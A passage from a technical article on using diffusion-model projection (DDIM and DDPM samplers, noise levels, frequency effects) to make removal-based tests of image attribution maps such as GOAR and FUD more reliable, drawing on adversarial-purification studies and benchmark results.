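| Standard deviation of the random change where V = 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

DDPM therefore removes more of the off-manifold component but loses more content and adds more randomness. Its advantage matters most for large shifts. In the two-pixel example, suppose a test shifts every image of one class by (−0.8, +0.8) and every image of the other class by (+0.8, −0.8). A retrained classifier could still identify the class from the contrast between the pixels in about 98% of cases after DDIM, compared with about 51% after DDPM.

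Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind DiffPure, proved a general version of this result in *The Blessing of Randomness*. They compared the distribution of edited images with the distribution the sampler is designed for at each noise level. As denoising proceeds, a stochastic sampler reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, while a deterministic sampler leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes an exact score.

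The gap is smaller in trained networks. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) added small random changes to CIFAR-10 images and held the sampler's noise fixed. At timestep 100 of 1,000, DDIM kept 28% of the length of a change and DDPM kept 23%. At timestep 10, DDIM kept 64% and DDPM kept 55%.

Liu and Wei also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, raising the average distance from about 1.1 to 2.8 with DDIM and to 3.6 with DDPM. The smaller increase with DDIM supports Park and colleagues' reason for choosing it, but DDPM is worth trying in a retraining test if the label still leaks.

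Purification benchmarks exaggerate DDPM's advantage over deterministic samplers for explanation evaluation. Nie and colleagues' stochastic sampler reached 70.64% accuracy on attacked images, while a deterministic one reached 39.86%. But the attacks used gradients computed through the purifier, and randomness makes those gradients less useful. When Liu and Wei let the attack use the same random noise as the defence, accuracy with DDPM fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Attribution maps come from the classifier alone and aren't optimised to defeat the projection, so this benefit of randomness doesn't matter when evaluating them.

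### The number of steps and passes

Lee and Kim (2023) varied the sampling settings on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. As they increased the starting timestep, accuracy on attacked images rose until about 200 and then fell, while clean accuracy fell throughout. DDPM was more accurate on attacked images at low timesteps, but DDIM was more accurate on both clean and attacked images beyond 200. Using more denoising steps to remove the same amount of noise also improved accuracy on attacked images, especially with DDPM.

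They then replaced the single pass with eight: four from timestep 30, two from 50 and two from 125. Using DDPM and combining the predictions of ten runs, they reached 55.82% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% for both.

The images change by different amounts despite the equal clean accuracy. Under the Gaussian approximation, the eight passes keep 64% of a deviation in a direction where V is 1, whereas one DDPM pass from timestep 100 keeps 90%. An explanation test needs the remaining evidence to stay intact, so the eight-pass schedule's success in purification is a weak reason to adopt it.

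Some purifiers use guidance, which pulls the output towards the input during denoising. In Lee and Kim's tests, guidance by structural similarity raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75%, but lowered accuracy under their strongest attack from 38.44% to 6.88%. It hardly changed accuracy under a weaker attack that only approximated the purifier's gradients. In an explanation test, guidance could therefore preserve more of the image's content, but it could also preserve the implausible change introduced by the perturbation.

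### Random seeds and the ranking of attribution methods

Projection with DDIM is still random because, as *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points out, it adds random noise to the image before denoising. Liu and Wei measured the effect of this noise on a set of slightly different copies of one image. The outputs lay about 0.24 from their average when the noise was fixed and 3.28 when it varied, almost 14 times as far. The ratio should be lower in explanation tests, which change the image more, but variation between seeds can still hide a small difference between two attribution methods.

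Suppose the noise gives each image's score a standard deviation of 0.2, and two methods differ by 0.005 on average. With 1,000 images and independent noise for each method, the test would rank the worse method first about 29% of the time. If both methods use the same seed for each image, and the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.9, this falls to about 4%. Averaging ten independent runs per method would also lower it to about 4%, but would take ten times the computation.

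The noise patterns from a single shared seed may happen to suit one method, so it is better to repeat the comparison with several shared seeds and check whether the ranking holds. Researchers should then average the classifier's outputs rather than the projected images, because an average of realistic images is usually not realistic.

Averaging over runs also recovers labels that a single run loses. Lee and Kim combined the predictions of 40 runs at timestep 200 and raised clean accuracy by 8.17 percentage points. In a retraining test, the equivalent is to repeat both the projection and the training with new seeds, which also captures the variation between training runs.

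### A tuning procedure

A researcher can choose all of these settings without looking at an attribution map:

1. Set aside validation images that neither the classifier nor the diffusion model has seen.
2. Project the unmodified images at a range of noise levels, such as timesteps 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300. Record the classifier's accuracy, the share of predictions that change and the typical change per pixel value.
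3. Add an artificial pattern to a random half of the images, as strong as the changes in the planned test. Project all the images and train a small classifier to detect the pattern.
4. Choose the lowest noise level at which detection is close to chance. If the loss in step 2 is too large at that level, try another diffusion model or sampler, or test weaker changes.
5. Repeat the projection with several seeds, and use enough of them to make the variation smaller than the differences between methods that matter.
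6. Fix the diffusion model, noise level, sampler, number of steps and seeds, and only then compute and compare attribution maps.

Step 3 is necessary because step 2 alone would always select zero noise. In a test such as GOAR, where the noise grows with the shift, step 6 should fix the rule that sets the noise level.

As a reference point for step 2, Chen and Lu found that DiffPure's output on clean ImageNet photographs had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels relative to the original, or a typical error of about 5% of the brightness range.

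Fixing the settings early also prevents researchers from choosing those that favour their own method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three adjustable settings in common faithfulness metrics and shows that they make the results open to manipulation. Projection adds several more settings. Researchers can still report results at neighbouring noise levels if they name the main setting in advance.

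The final comparison should include random maps and a measure of uncertainty. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of language models, compares each explanation with matched random ones and reports how often it outperforms them, with a confidence interval. The results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the test altered the text. If a ranking of image explanations reverses between neighbouring noise levels, the test hasn't established which method is better.

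## When the implausible part of the change is low-frequency

Tuning the projection means finding a noise level that removes a pattern but keeps the image's own content. For smooth patterns, such a level may not exist. Denoising easily removes fine grain but tends to keep broad shading and colour casts, so a smooth change can remain almost intact after projection and still reveal the label.

### Low and high frequencies in an image

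Every image is a sum of waves of light and dark that run across it in different directions. A wave's frequency, f, is the number of times it repeats across the image. Shading that runs from a bright left edge to a dark right edge consists mostly of waves with f near 1. A colour cast, such as the orange tint of a photograph taken by lamplight, has the lowest frequency because it changes every pixel by nearly the same amount. Film grain changes from one pixel to the next, so most of it is high-frequency. A wave can repeat at most 16 times across an image 32 pixels wide, since each repetition needs a light pixel and a dark one.

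The changes in explanation tests often mix frequencies. A blacked-out rectangle has sharp edges, which are high-frequency, but it also darkens a whole area, which is low-frequency. In the two-pixel example, whole-image projection removed the contrast and kept most of the darkening. In a photograph, projection would tend to turn the rectangle into a shadow or a dark object, so its position would still be visible. Inpainting avoids this because the masked region starts as pure noise.

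Attribution maps also range from fine grain, as in plain gradients, to broad blobs, as in Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM computes its scores on a coarse grid, often 7 × 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, and then enlarges the result, so its maps contain little above f = 3.5.

### The evidence behind the warning

In one sentence of their discussion, Park and colleagues write that the diffusion model may struggle to project an image when the off-manifold component of its attribution map is low-frequency. They did not test this and instead cite a study of adversarial attacks.

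*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 23 attacks against nine defences on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each attack altered photographs to mislead one classifier, and the researchers measured how often the altered photographs also misled others. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

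Three of the defences, including DiffPure and NRP, use a neural network to purify the image before classification. NRP's network is trained to undo smooth perturbations. The table shows the percentage of photographs misclassified for seven of the attacks. The typical change per value, as a share of the brightness range, is calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios that Zhao and colleagues report.

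| Attack | Kind of change | Typical change | No defence (DenseNet-121) | DiffPure | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 3.9% | 79.6% | 13.1% | 78.9% |
| DI | Grainy | 4.0% | 99.0% | 16.1% | 81.4% |
| MI | Grainy | 5.7% | 85.7% | 21.4% | 49.4% |
| GAP | Smooth | 5.5% | 82.1% | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| BIA | Smooth | 5.9% | 97.1% | 20.0% | 2.6% |
| CDA | Smooth | 6.2% | 99.2% | 62.0% | 3.9% |
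| RFA∞ | Smooth | 5.9% | 77.7% | 69.4% | 21.0% |

With DiffPure, 8.3% of unattacked photographs were also misclassified, so the baseline attack achieved very little, but CDA and RFA∞ still succeeded on most photographs. NRP, by contrast, stopped CDA almost completely but failed on most of the baseline and DI images. The CDA images could therefore be cleaned, and DiffPure's weakness seems to depend on the type of change.

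DiffPure stopped most GAP and BIA attacks, although their changes are also smooth. The study's five attacks from the smooth family, including CDA, had an average success rate of 33% against DiffPure, compared with 18% for the eight grainy attacks. Without CDA, the smooth family's average falls to 26%. The size of the change can't fully explain CDA's success either, because MI and BIA made changes almost as large and mostly failed.

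RFA∞'s 69.4% success rate is weaker evidence about DiffPure than it appears, because the attack is difficult for most defences. It also succeeded on 62.0% and 53.4% of photographs against two classifiers trained to resist similar attacks. CDA succeeded on only 26.0% and 22.6% against the same classifiers, so its success against DiffPure is stronger evidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DiffPure's Gaussian noise "might" be unable to remove smooth, low-frequency perturbations. In a later version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), they omit the "might" and attribute the failure to DiffPure's reliance on high-frequency Gaussian noise. This isn't quite right, because the noise has the same power at every frequency, and only the photograph's power varies. They also infer that the perturbations are smooth from the type of attack and from pictures of them. Measuring the spectra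 might have explained why GAP and BIA failed.

More recent attacks are more damaging. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu) found that low-frequency changes defeat diffusion purification even when the classifier takes a majority vote over several purified copies. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under such changes for both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure. These are worst cases, because the attackers optimised the changes to get past the purifier and attribution methods do not.

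### Why moderate noise leaves smooth content legible

Suppose an attack brightens a 16 × 16 patch evenly by 0.125 on the scale from −1 to 1, about the largest change that Zhao and colleagues allowed. They ran DiffPure at timestep 150, which adds noise of about 0.52. At a single pixel, the noise is about four times as large as the change, but averaging over the patch's 256 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.03, roughly a quarter of the change. A denoiser that uses the whole patch can therefore clearly detect the brightening, which doesn't resemble noise.

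In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, so broad shading is strong and fine detail is weak. The added noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) show in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* that how much the noise disrupts a wave's phase, or position, depends on the signal-to-noise ratio at its frequency. Moderate noise therefore hides fine detail but leaves smooth content recognizable.

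The shrinkage formula gives the size of the effect if we treat each wave as a separate direction in image space. Let the variance of a wave be V = 10/f². The sampler then keeps these shares of its strength:

| Frequency f | DDIM, noise 0.56 | DDPM, noise 0.56 | DDIM, noise 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 69% |
| 10 | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| 30 | 18% | 3% | 9% |

GOAR uses a noise level of 1.12 for a shift of length 20. Even at that noise level, a wave with f = 1 loses only 6% of its strength. Replacing DDIM with the stochastic DDPM sampler makes almost no difference at f = 1, although it helps a great deal with fine patterns.

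The factor of 10 roughly fits CIFAR-10, where images have frequencies only up to 16. The factor grows with the number of pixels, because averaging over more pixels cancels more noise. For photographs 224 pixels wide, it would be about 300, and DDIM would keep about 72% of a wave even at f = 30. In both cases, the image and the noise of 0.56 are equally strong for waves roughly six or seven pixels long, and much broader waves survive. A Grad-CAM map on a 7 × 7 grid has cells 32 pixels wide, and by this calculation DDIM would keep at least 99% of each of its waves up to f = 3.5.

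When a diffusion model generates an image from pure noise, the broad layout also emerges first, while the noise is still strong, and fine detail comes later. With V = 10, a wave with f = 1 becomes stronger than the noise at about timestep 485. Even for a shift of length 20, GOAR starts denoising well below that timestep, when the layout is already largely fixed.

### What the Gaussian calculation leaves out

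The calculation treats all waves as independent, so any strong, smooth shading counts as realistic, and a smooth change in brightness would have almost no off-manifold component. But in real photographs, shading follows the shapes of objects, shadows agree with the light, and a green cast rarely covers exactly one half of a face. A trained denoiser could therefore correct smooth content that conflicts with the rest of the picture. Wang and Vastola's measurements are compatible with this, since a single Gaussian no longer described the networks' behaviour well at a noise level of 0.56.

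How much of a low-frequency change DDIM keeps also depends on the change's colour. The red, green and blue values of a photograph usually rise and fall together, so smooth changes in colour are less common than smooth changes in brightness. If a colour cast had a hundredth of the variance assumed above, V would be 0.1 at f = 1, and DDIM would keep only 49% of the cast.

However, the denoiser has limited evidence of a conflict, because much of that evidence is in edges and textures, which the noise hides. The sampler then generates new detail, most easily the kind that fits the remaining shading. Meng and colleagues relied on this to turn coarse paintings into photographs while keeping the broad areas of colour. An explanation test may need to remove those areas.

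The projected image can then be a plausible photograph that still carries the low-frequency pattern. Suppose a test darkens the left side of every cat picture and the right side of every dog picture. After projection, each picture might look like an ordinary photograph with a shadow on one side, but across the dataset the side of the shadow would predict the label. Checking how realistic the projected images look would not reveal this.

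### Purification results that seem to disagree

Amerehi and Healy conclude that diffusion purification works against perturbations from low to high frequencies. In their examples, attacks on ResNet-50 produced mostly high-frequency distortion, while attacks on ViT-B and Swin-B produced middle-to-low-frequency distortion. If lower-frequency changes were always harder to remove, purification should have done worse for ViT-B and Swin-B.

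The purifier did better. At timestep 0.15, ResNet-50 was 4.5 percentage points less accurate on purified attacked images than on purified clean images. The gap was only 1.2 points for ViT-B and 1.5 for Swin-B. These results count against any simple rule that low-frequency changes defeat diffusion models.

The changes were very small, though. The optimisation penalised their size, and Amerehi and Healy magnified them 20 times to make them visible. If a change only just pushes an image across the classifier's decision boundary, redrawing the image's fine detail may push it back, even if most of the smooth perturbation remains. Restored accuracy therefore shows that the attack stopped working, but not that the diffusion model removed the pattern. GOAR's shifts are much larger, and a retrained classifier can learn to use whatever remains of them.

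Frequency also helps explain purification's good record. Pei and colleagues compared clean and attacked images across several classifiers and attacks. They found that damage to both the amplitude (strength) and phase (position of the crests) of each wave tended to increase with frequency. Ordinary attacks therefore do most of their damage at high frequencies, where added noise hides it best, so purification's success against them is mostly evidence about changes that are easy to remove.

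At each denoising step, their remedy copies the low-frequency amplitudes from the attacked image into the estimate of the clean image and keeps the low-frequency phases within a set range of the attacked image's. This makes sense when the attack has barely changed those frequencies. Compared with DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the remedy raised accuracy on clean images from 90.07% to 92.19% and accuracy under a standard suite of attacks from 63.60% to 77.35%.

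In GOAR, the same step would restore the smooth part of the subtracted map whenever the denoiser changed it. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with noise weighted towards the weaker frequency bands, which are mostly the high ones. With a CLIP classifier, it reached 94.14% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 86.52% for DiffPure and 94.73% without purification. This is an excellent result for an adversarial defence, but the method would probably preserve even more of a smooth off-manifold component. A purifier's ranking on attack benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to its value as a projection step. These are inferences from how the methods work, as neither team tested its method on explanations.

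### How a surviving pattern changes the score

In a retraining test, a pattern that survives projection can leak the label if it is similar within each class and different between classes. The retrained model's accuracy then stays high, so GOAR underrates the attribution method.

Suppose the maps for two classes are the same wave with f = 1 but opposite signs, and the test scales each map to a length of 10 and subtracts it from the image. With V = 10, the natural strength of this wave has a standard deviation of 3.2. A classifier that measures only this wave would be right in 99.9% of cases both before projection and after projection at GOAR's noise level of 0.72, so projection does not reduce the leak.

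It is tempting to conclude that smooth maps always suffer more than grainy ones, but the Gaussian case doesn't support this. Natural variation is also greatest at low frequencies, which helps to hide a smooth pattern. If each class shares a pattern of length 1, these are the accuracies of an ideal classifier that reads only the pattern, with noise of 0.56:

| Frequency of the shared pattern | Before projection | After DDIM |
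|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94% |

Projection reduces the leak from the fine pattern and leaves the leak from the smooth pattern unchanged, but the fine pattern is still easier to read. Surviving projection therefore doesn't by itself make a smooth pattern the worse leak.

The leak could still be worse for smooth maps because they overlap more. Grainy maps differ from pixel to pixel even between two similar photographs, so much of their length may cancel out in the class average, while broad blobs in roughly the same place add up. If smooth maps within a class shared a pattern of length 10 and grainy maps shared one of length 0.3, the ideal classifier would be right 99.9% of the time for the smooth pattern at f = 1 and 68% of the time for the grainy one at f = 10. How much real maps overlap is an empirical question. The leak also requires the class averages to differ, so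 there would be none if every map were the same blob in the centre of the picture.

A smooth pattern shared across images can survive projection, and a network can easily learn to recognise it. Zhao and colleagues found that the CDA attack adds a similar pattern to different photographs and makes classifiers label almost all of them "harp". After DiffPure, the attack still misled the classifier on 62.0% of photographs. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to identify which attack had altered an image, using 400 training images per attack, and it recognised all 100 CDA test images. That test did not include purification.

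The bias can also run in the other direction, because the part of a map that survives projection removes evidence as well as leaking information. At a noise level of 0.56, a coarse map keeps almost all of its length, while the random vectors GOAR uses as a control keep roughly half, because most of their energy is at high frequencies. Even a meaningless smooth map would therefore move CIFAR-10 images about twice as far as the control does, and might remove more evidence just because of that extra distance. A grainy map that correctly marks fine texture is at a disadvantage, because projection undoes much of its shift. A fairer control for a coarse map is a random map with the same share of energy at each frequency.

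GOAR's published experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Park and colleagues tested six attribution methods on image datasets. All six score individual pixels, and none is a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. Without projection, the gradients of the retrained classifiers showed grid-like patterns, which disappeared with projection. Grids are high-frequency, so this supports projection in the case where it should work best. The claim that smooth maps fare worse under GOAR remains an inference until someone tests them.

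### Checking what survives

Comparing two projected images shows how much of a map remains at each frequency:

1. Project the original image and the shifted image from the same timestep with the same random noise.
2. Subtract the second output from the first. The result is the residual, the part of the shift that survived projection.
3. Use a Fourier transform to split the residual and the original map into frequency bands.
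4. In each band, multiply the residual by the map value by value, add up the products, and divide by the map's total squared strength.

A result of 1 in a band means that the map fully survived, and 0 means that it disappeared. In the Gaussian case, the noise cancels in step 2 and the results match the percentages in the frequency table above. Many researchers would instead report the energy kept, which is the ratio of squared strengths. A wave that keeps 98% of its strength keeps 97% of its energy, and one that keeps 18% keeps only 3%. With a real diffusion model, the energy ratio also counts any new detail that the sampler drew differently in the two images, so both measures are worth reporting.

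GOAR is supposed to preserve the realistic part of a shift, so high survival at low frequencies isn't necessarily a fault. The next step is to train a small classifier to predict the label from the residual alone. If it can't beat chance on new images, the surviving shift probably doesn't leak the label. Above-chance accuracy is harder to interpret because GOAR retrains its model on whole photographs, where natural shading may hide the pattern.

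A more direct test swaps maps between images. An evaluator takes photographs of a single class, such as cats, and subtracts maps made for dog pictures from a random half of them and maps made for aeroplane pictures from the other half, with all maps scaled to the same length. The evaluator then projects all the photographs with independent noise and trains a classifier to tell the two halves apart. Since the photographs share a class, any accuracy above 50% on new images must come from the maps. Repeating the test with only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of each map shows which frequencies cause the leak. The borrowed maps don't follow the shapes in the pictures, which might make them easier or harder to detect than the maps in a real GOAR run.

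A quick preliminary check is to shrink the projected images to 4 × 4 pixels, which leaves only the broadest shading and colour. If a classifier does better on thumbnails of the shifted images than of the unshifted ones, the shift has added label information at low frequencies. Looking at the images is less reliable because a faint shadow looks like part of the scene, unlike a grid, which stands out in a saliency map.

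### The price of more noise

Adding more noise is the obvious response, but it is an expensive one. Pei and colleagues report the accuracy of ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs after DiffPure at three timesteps. The last two columns show how much of a smooth wave would remain according to the Gaussian calculation with V = 300/f²:

| Timestep | Noise level | Accuracy on clean images | Kept at f = 1 | Kept at f = 3.5 |
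|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.72 | 73.96% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.24 | 72.85% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 400 | 2.04 | 61.71% | 99% | 92% |

Doubling the timestep from 200 to 400 lowers clean accuracy by more than 12 percentage points, yet almost all of the smooth pattern would remain. Accuracy on attacked images also peaked at timestep 300 and then fell. *NADD* (2026) describes the same conflict between noise and the quality of the reconstructed image as a constraint on existing purifiers.

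Reducing a wave with f = 1 to a tenth of its strength would take far more noise. For CIFAR-10, with V = 10, the noise level would have to be about 31, which corresponds to timestep 825. Photographs typically change class earlier, at around timesteps 600 to 700. For pictures 224 pixels wide, even the last timestep would not add quite enough noise.

Adding extra noise only to the low frequencies wouldn't solve the problem either. A linear denoiser shrinks a smooth change and the photograph's own smooth content by the same factor, so it can't remove the change and keep the content. Separating them requires a model that can identify which shading belongs to the scene. The denoiser would also need training on that kind of noise.

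Optimisation-based purifiers may be better at removing low-frequency changes. In the low-frequency test where DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0.0%, *TARO* reports 85.41% for one such purifier and 90.10% for its own. Like Amerehi and Healy's results, these figures show that the classifier recovered the right label, but not that the smooth pattern was gone. The map-swapping test could check directly whether the pattern remained.

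## Checking whether projection makes the evaluation more accurate

A realistic image can still reveal its label, so projection must also make a test better at separating accurate attribution maps from inaccurate ones. Nobody knows the correct map for a real image classifier, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers try the test on artificial problems with known answers, give it deliberately useless maps, measure the realism of the altered images, or check how orderly the results are. Running the same test with and without projection gives the clearest evidence, but most published experiments compare tests that differ in several ways.

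### Artificial data with a known direction

Park and colleagues first tried GOAR on their synthetic samples of 64 values, which have a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The classes differ along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the gradient v of a trained network points the same way. The researchers then spoiled this gradient by mixing it with a random vector w of length 1:

v_λ = λ · v + (1 − λ) · w

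At λ = 1 the map is the correct direction, and at λ = 0 it is pure noise. The closer the map was to the gradient, the sooner and further accuracy fell under GOAR. Under ROAR and ROAD, the results for all noise levels overlapped.

GOAR's result follows from the geometry. The class centres are 16 apart, so each class must move 8 towards the other before they merge. If the gradient also has length 1, a shift must be about 11 long at λ = 0.5, and about 25 long at λ = 0.25, to cover that distance.

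The identical curves for ROAR and ROAD are weaker evidence against these tests than they seem. All 64 values are equally informative, so the correct map gives them all the same score and any removal order is equally good. Noise changes the map's direction but can't make its ranking wrong, so a removal test should give the same result at every noise level.

The experiment is also a weak test of projection. The noise in the maps is unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the label even if it stayed in the samples. Within each class, the data vary equally in all 64 directions, so there is no thin manifold to project onto. GOAR might have done just as well here without a diffusion model.

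### Agreement with the coefficients of a linear model

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for explanations of tabular data (records with a fixed set of columns). Some of its models are logistic regressions, which add up the columns with fixed weights and convert the sum into a probability. These weights, or coefficients, can serve as the correct answer for an attribution map. Feature agreement is the overlap between the features ranked highest by the map and by the coefficients. Sign agreement compares the signs of the top features, and four other measures compare rankings.

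Park and colleagues used this benchmark to evaluate GOAR, ROAR and Eval-X. For each test, they measured the correlation between how closely the attribution methods agreed with the ground truth and how much accuracy loss the methods caused. A correlation near +1 means that the test favours methods that match the ground truth, and a negative correlation means that it tends to favour methods that don't. Of the three datasets, Heloc contains credit records, Adult contains census records for predicting income, and the third is synthetic.

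| Dataset | Measure of agreement | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heloc | Feature agreement | +0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Heloc | Rank correlation | +0.82 | −0.80 | −0.26 |
| Adult | Feature agreement | +0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Adult | Sign agreement | +0.15 | −0.77 | +0.75 |
| Synthetic | Feature agreement | +0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |
| Synthetic | Rank correlation | +0.53 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

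GOAR had the highest correlation in 17 of 18 comparisons across three datasets and six measures. The exception was sign agreement on Adult, where its correlation was only +0.15, with a margin of 0.20. This is odd because subtracting a feature's score with the wrong sign moves the record in the wrong direction, so GOAR should be sensitive to signs.

The 18 comparisons provide much less evidence than 18 independent ones would, because the six measures overlap. Each correlation also covers only a handful of maps. With seven maps (six methods and a random control), a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. GOAR's correlation for feature agreement on Heloc exceeds this threshold, but ROAR's and Eval-X's don't.

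Linear models reduce the variety further. Ancona and colleagues proved that on a linear model, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline and several other methods all output each feature's weight multiplied by its value. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does too. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both output the weights alone. If the maps in this experiment explain the logistic regression itself, the six methods produce only two main kinds of map, and the correlation mostly reflects which kind scores better on the test.

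### Does this ground truth favour gradients?

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* notes that a linear model's gradient equals its weights, so plain gradients match this ground truth by definition. In Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all got perfect scores on logistic regression. Integrated Gradients can do this in general only if the software omits the method's final multiplication by the input.

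A linear model has more than one reasonable attribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both the weights and the weights multiplied by the feature values as natural. In the earlier investment example, the weights correspond to the slopes and the products to the contributions.

In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues object that using coefficients as ground truth favours gradient methods and gives every input the same explanation. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes the same point about OpenXAI and proposes ground-truth scores that depend on each record's feature values.

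GOAR also favours directions such as gradients, so its high correlations may partly reflect a preference that it shares with the benchmark. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter:

| Maps | Accuracy lost under the test | Agreement with weights | Agreement with weights × values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gradient methods | 40 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Four contribution methods | 20 points | 0.5 | 1.0 |
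| One set of random vectors | 10 points | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the same test and results, the correlation between accuracy lost and agreement is +1.00 if the weights are the ground truth and −0.19 if the weighted values are. The bias could help ROAR in the same way, because replacing a feature with zero in a linear model removes exactly its weight times its value. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with both kinds of ground truth.

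OpenXAI's synthetic dataset takes its ground truth from the features that determined the labels. Agarwal and colleagues explain a common problem with such datasets. If only features A and B determine the label, but C and D are correlated with them, an accurate model may use C and D, and the benchmark would then mark a correct explanation of that model as wrong. They avoid this by generating well-separated clusters of samples and making the features independent within each cluster, so that any accurate model must follow the ground truth.

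That guarantee makes projection harder to test. Altering a photograph moves it off the data manifold by breaking the dependencies between pixels. A dataset with independent features has few such dependencies, so projection has little to correct.

A planted shortcut would be a better test for images. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers insert words that predict the label, verify that the trained model relies on them and check whether explanations rank them highly. For images, researchers could stamp a small symbol onto most pictures of one class and confirm that adding or removing it changes the classifier's prediction. A good evaluation should give a higher score to a map that marks the symbol than to one that marks an equally large patch elsewhere. Researchers would also have to train the diffusion model on stamped pictures, because otherwise it would tend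 to erase the symbol from every image.

### Random maps and the test without projection

Park and colleagues also ran GOAR on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The six attribution methods scored almost the same under ROAR and ROAD, all below the random control. Their scores differed more under GOAR, which ranked plain gradients and SmoothGrad highest. These two methods also ranked highest on three small tabular datasets.

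The researchers then ran GOAR without the diffusion model. The methods became hard to tell apart, and all scored below random again. The grid-like patterns in the retrained classifiers' gradients appeared only in this version. With projection, the gradients resembled those of a classifier trained on the original images.

A score below random could be accurate for a map that consistently marks pixels the model ignores, but six established methods are unlikely to all do this. The more likely cause is a leak from patterns shared by maps of the same class.

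This is the most direct published evidence for projection, because the two versions of the test differ only in that step. But projection weakens the random control, since it removes most of a random shift and less of a structured one. Attribution methods could therefore begin to score above the random control even if the leak remained. The missing grids suggest that projection does reduce the leak, although this evidence comes from a few gradient images, which would not reveal a smooth pattern.

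Comparing the accuracy curves separately would help show whether projection closes a leak or weakens the control. Closing a leak should lower the accuracy of classifiers retrained on images shifted along real maps, while weakening the control should raise the accuracy of those retrained on images shifted along random maps. Both curves should start from images that have been projected but not shifted.

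Random vectors also look nothing like real maps, so a stricter control would use maps from a classifier with random weights. Sarpong and Commey recommend randomising a model's weights to check attribution methods, because a map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the model has learned. The same maps can test the evaluation, because they often follow edges in the image, as real maps do, but contain nothing that the trained classifier learned. If they score as well as real maps, the evaluation is probably giving high scores for texture.

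Because Zhu and colleagues did not include a random ranking, nobody can tell how far FUD's published scores lie above chance.

### Can a detector recognise the altered images?

Realism is easier to measure than faithfulness. Zhu and colleagues ran a detector on ordinary photographs and on the images that different tests produce. The detector combines the classifier's scores for all classes into a single "energy" value, which tends to differ between images that resemble the classifier's training data and images that don't.

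They report the result as AUROC. Here, it is the probability that the detector rates a random altered image as stranger than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 means that the detector is guessing, so the altered images are undetectable to it, while 1 means that it always identifies them. The last column below converts the reported signal-to-noise ratio into a typical difference from the original image, as a share of the brightness range:

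| Test | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 | Typical difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion/deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 | 30% |
| Infidelity | 0.780 | 0.818 | 15% |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 | 12% |
| Gevaert et al. | 0.769 | 0.668 | 6% |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 | 5% |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect with both classifiers, but with ResNet-50 the detector could still pick out the FUD image in about 69% of pairs.

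Much of the improvement doesn't require a diffusion model. ROAD fills each removed pixel from its neighbours. With ResNet-50, its reduction in AUROC relative to insertion and deletion was almost nine-tenths of FUD's. With ViT-B/16 it was about half, and Gevaert and colleagues' method came within 0.023 of FUD's AUROC. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error, so a gap that small may not be meaningful.

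The detector is also not independent of FUD. It computes its energy value from a classifier's outputs, and FUD uses the tested classifier's gradient to change that classifier's outputs while generating the image. If the detector uses the same classifier, part of FUD's advantage could come from this overlap. Results from a detector built on an unrelated network would be more convincing.

Zhu and colleagues define "in-distribution" relative to the model, so an image can count as in-distribution even if it looks unnatural to people. This makes sense when testing one particular model. But an adversarial image may lead the model to produce outputs like those for a familiar photograph, so a detector based on outputs could classify it as in-distribution.

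### Closeness to the original image

FUD also did best on most measures of image quality. Its average structural similarity to the original was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for insertion and deletion and 0.72 for the method of Gevaert and colleagues. Gevaert and colleagues' method did better on a version of this measure that compares images at several scales, scoring 0.86 to FUD's 0.78.

These figures measure how similar the altered image is to the original photograph. A test that returned every photograph unchanged would achieve perfect similarity and an AUROC of 0.5, but it would give every attribution map the same score because it removed nothing. Similarity to the original is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and in a test based on removal it can be a sign that the removal failed.

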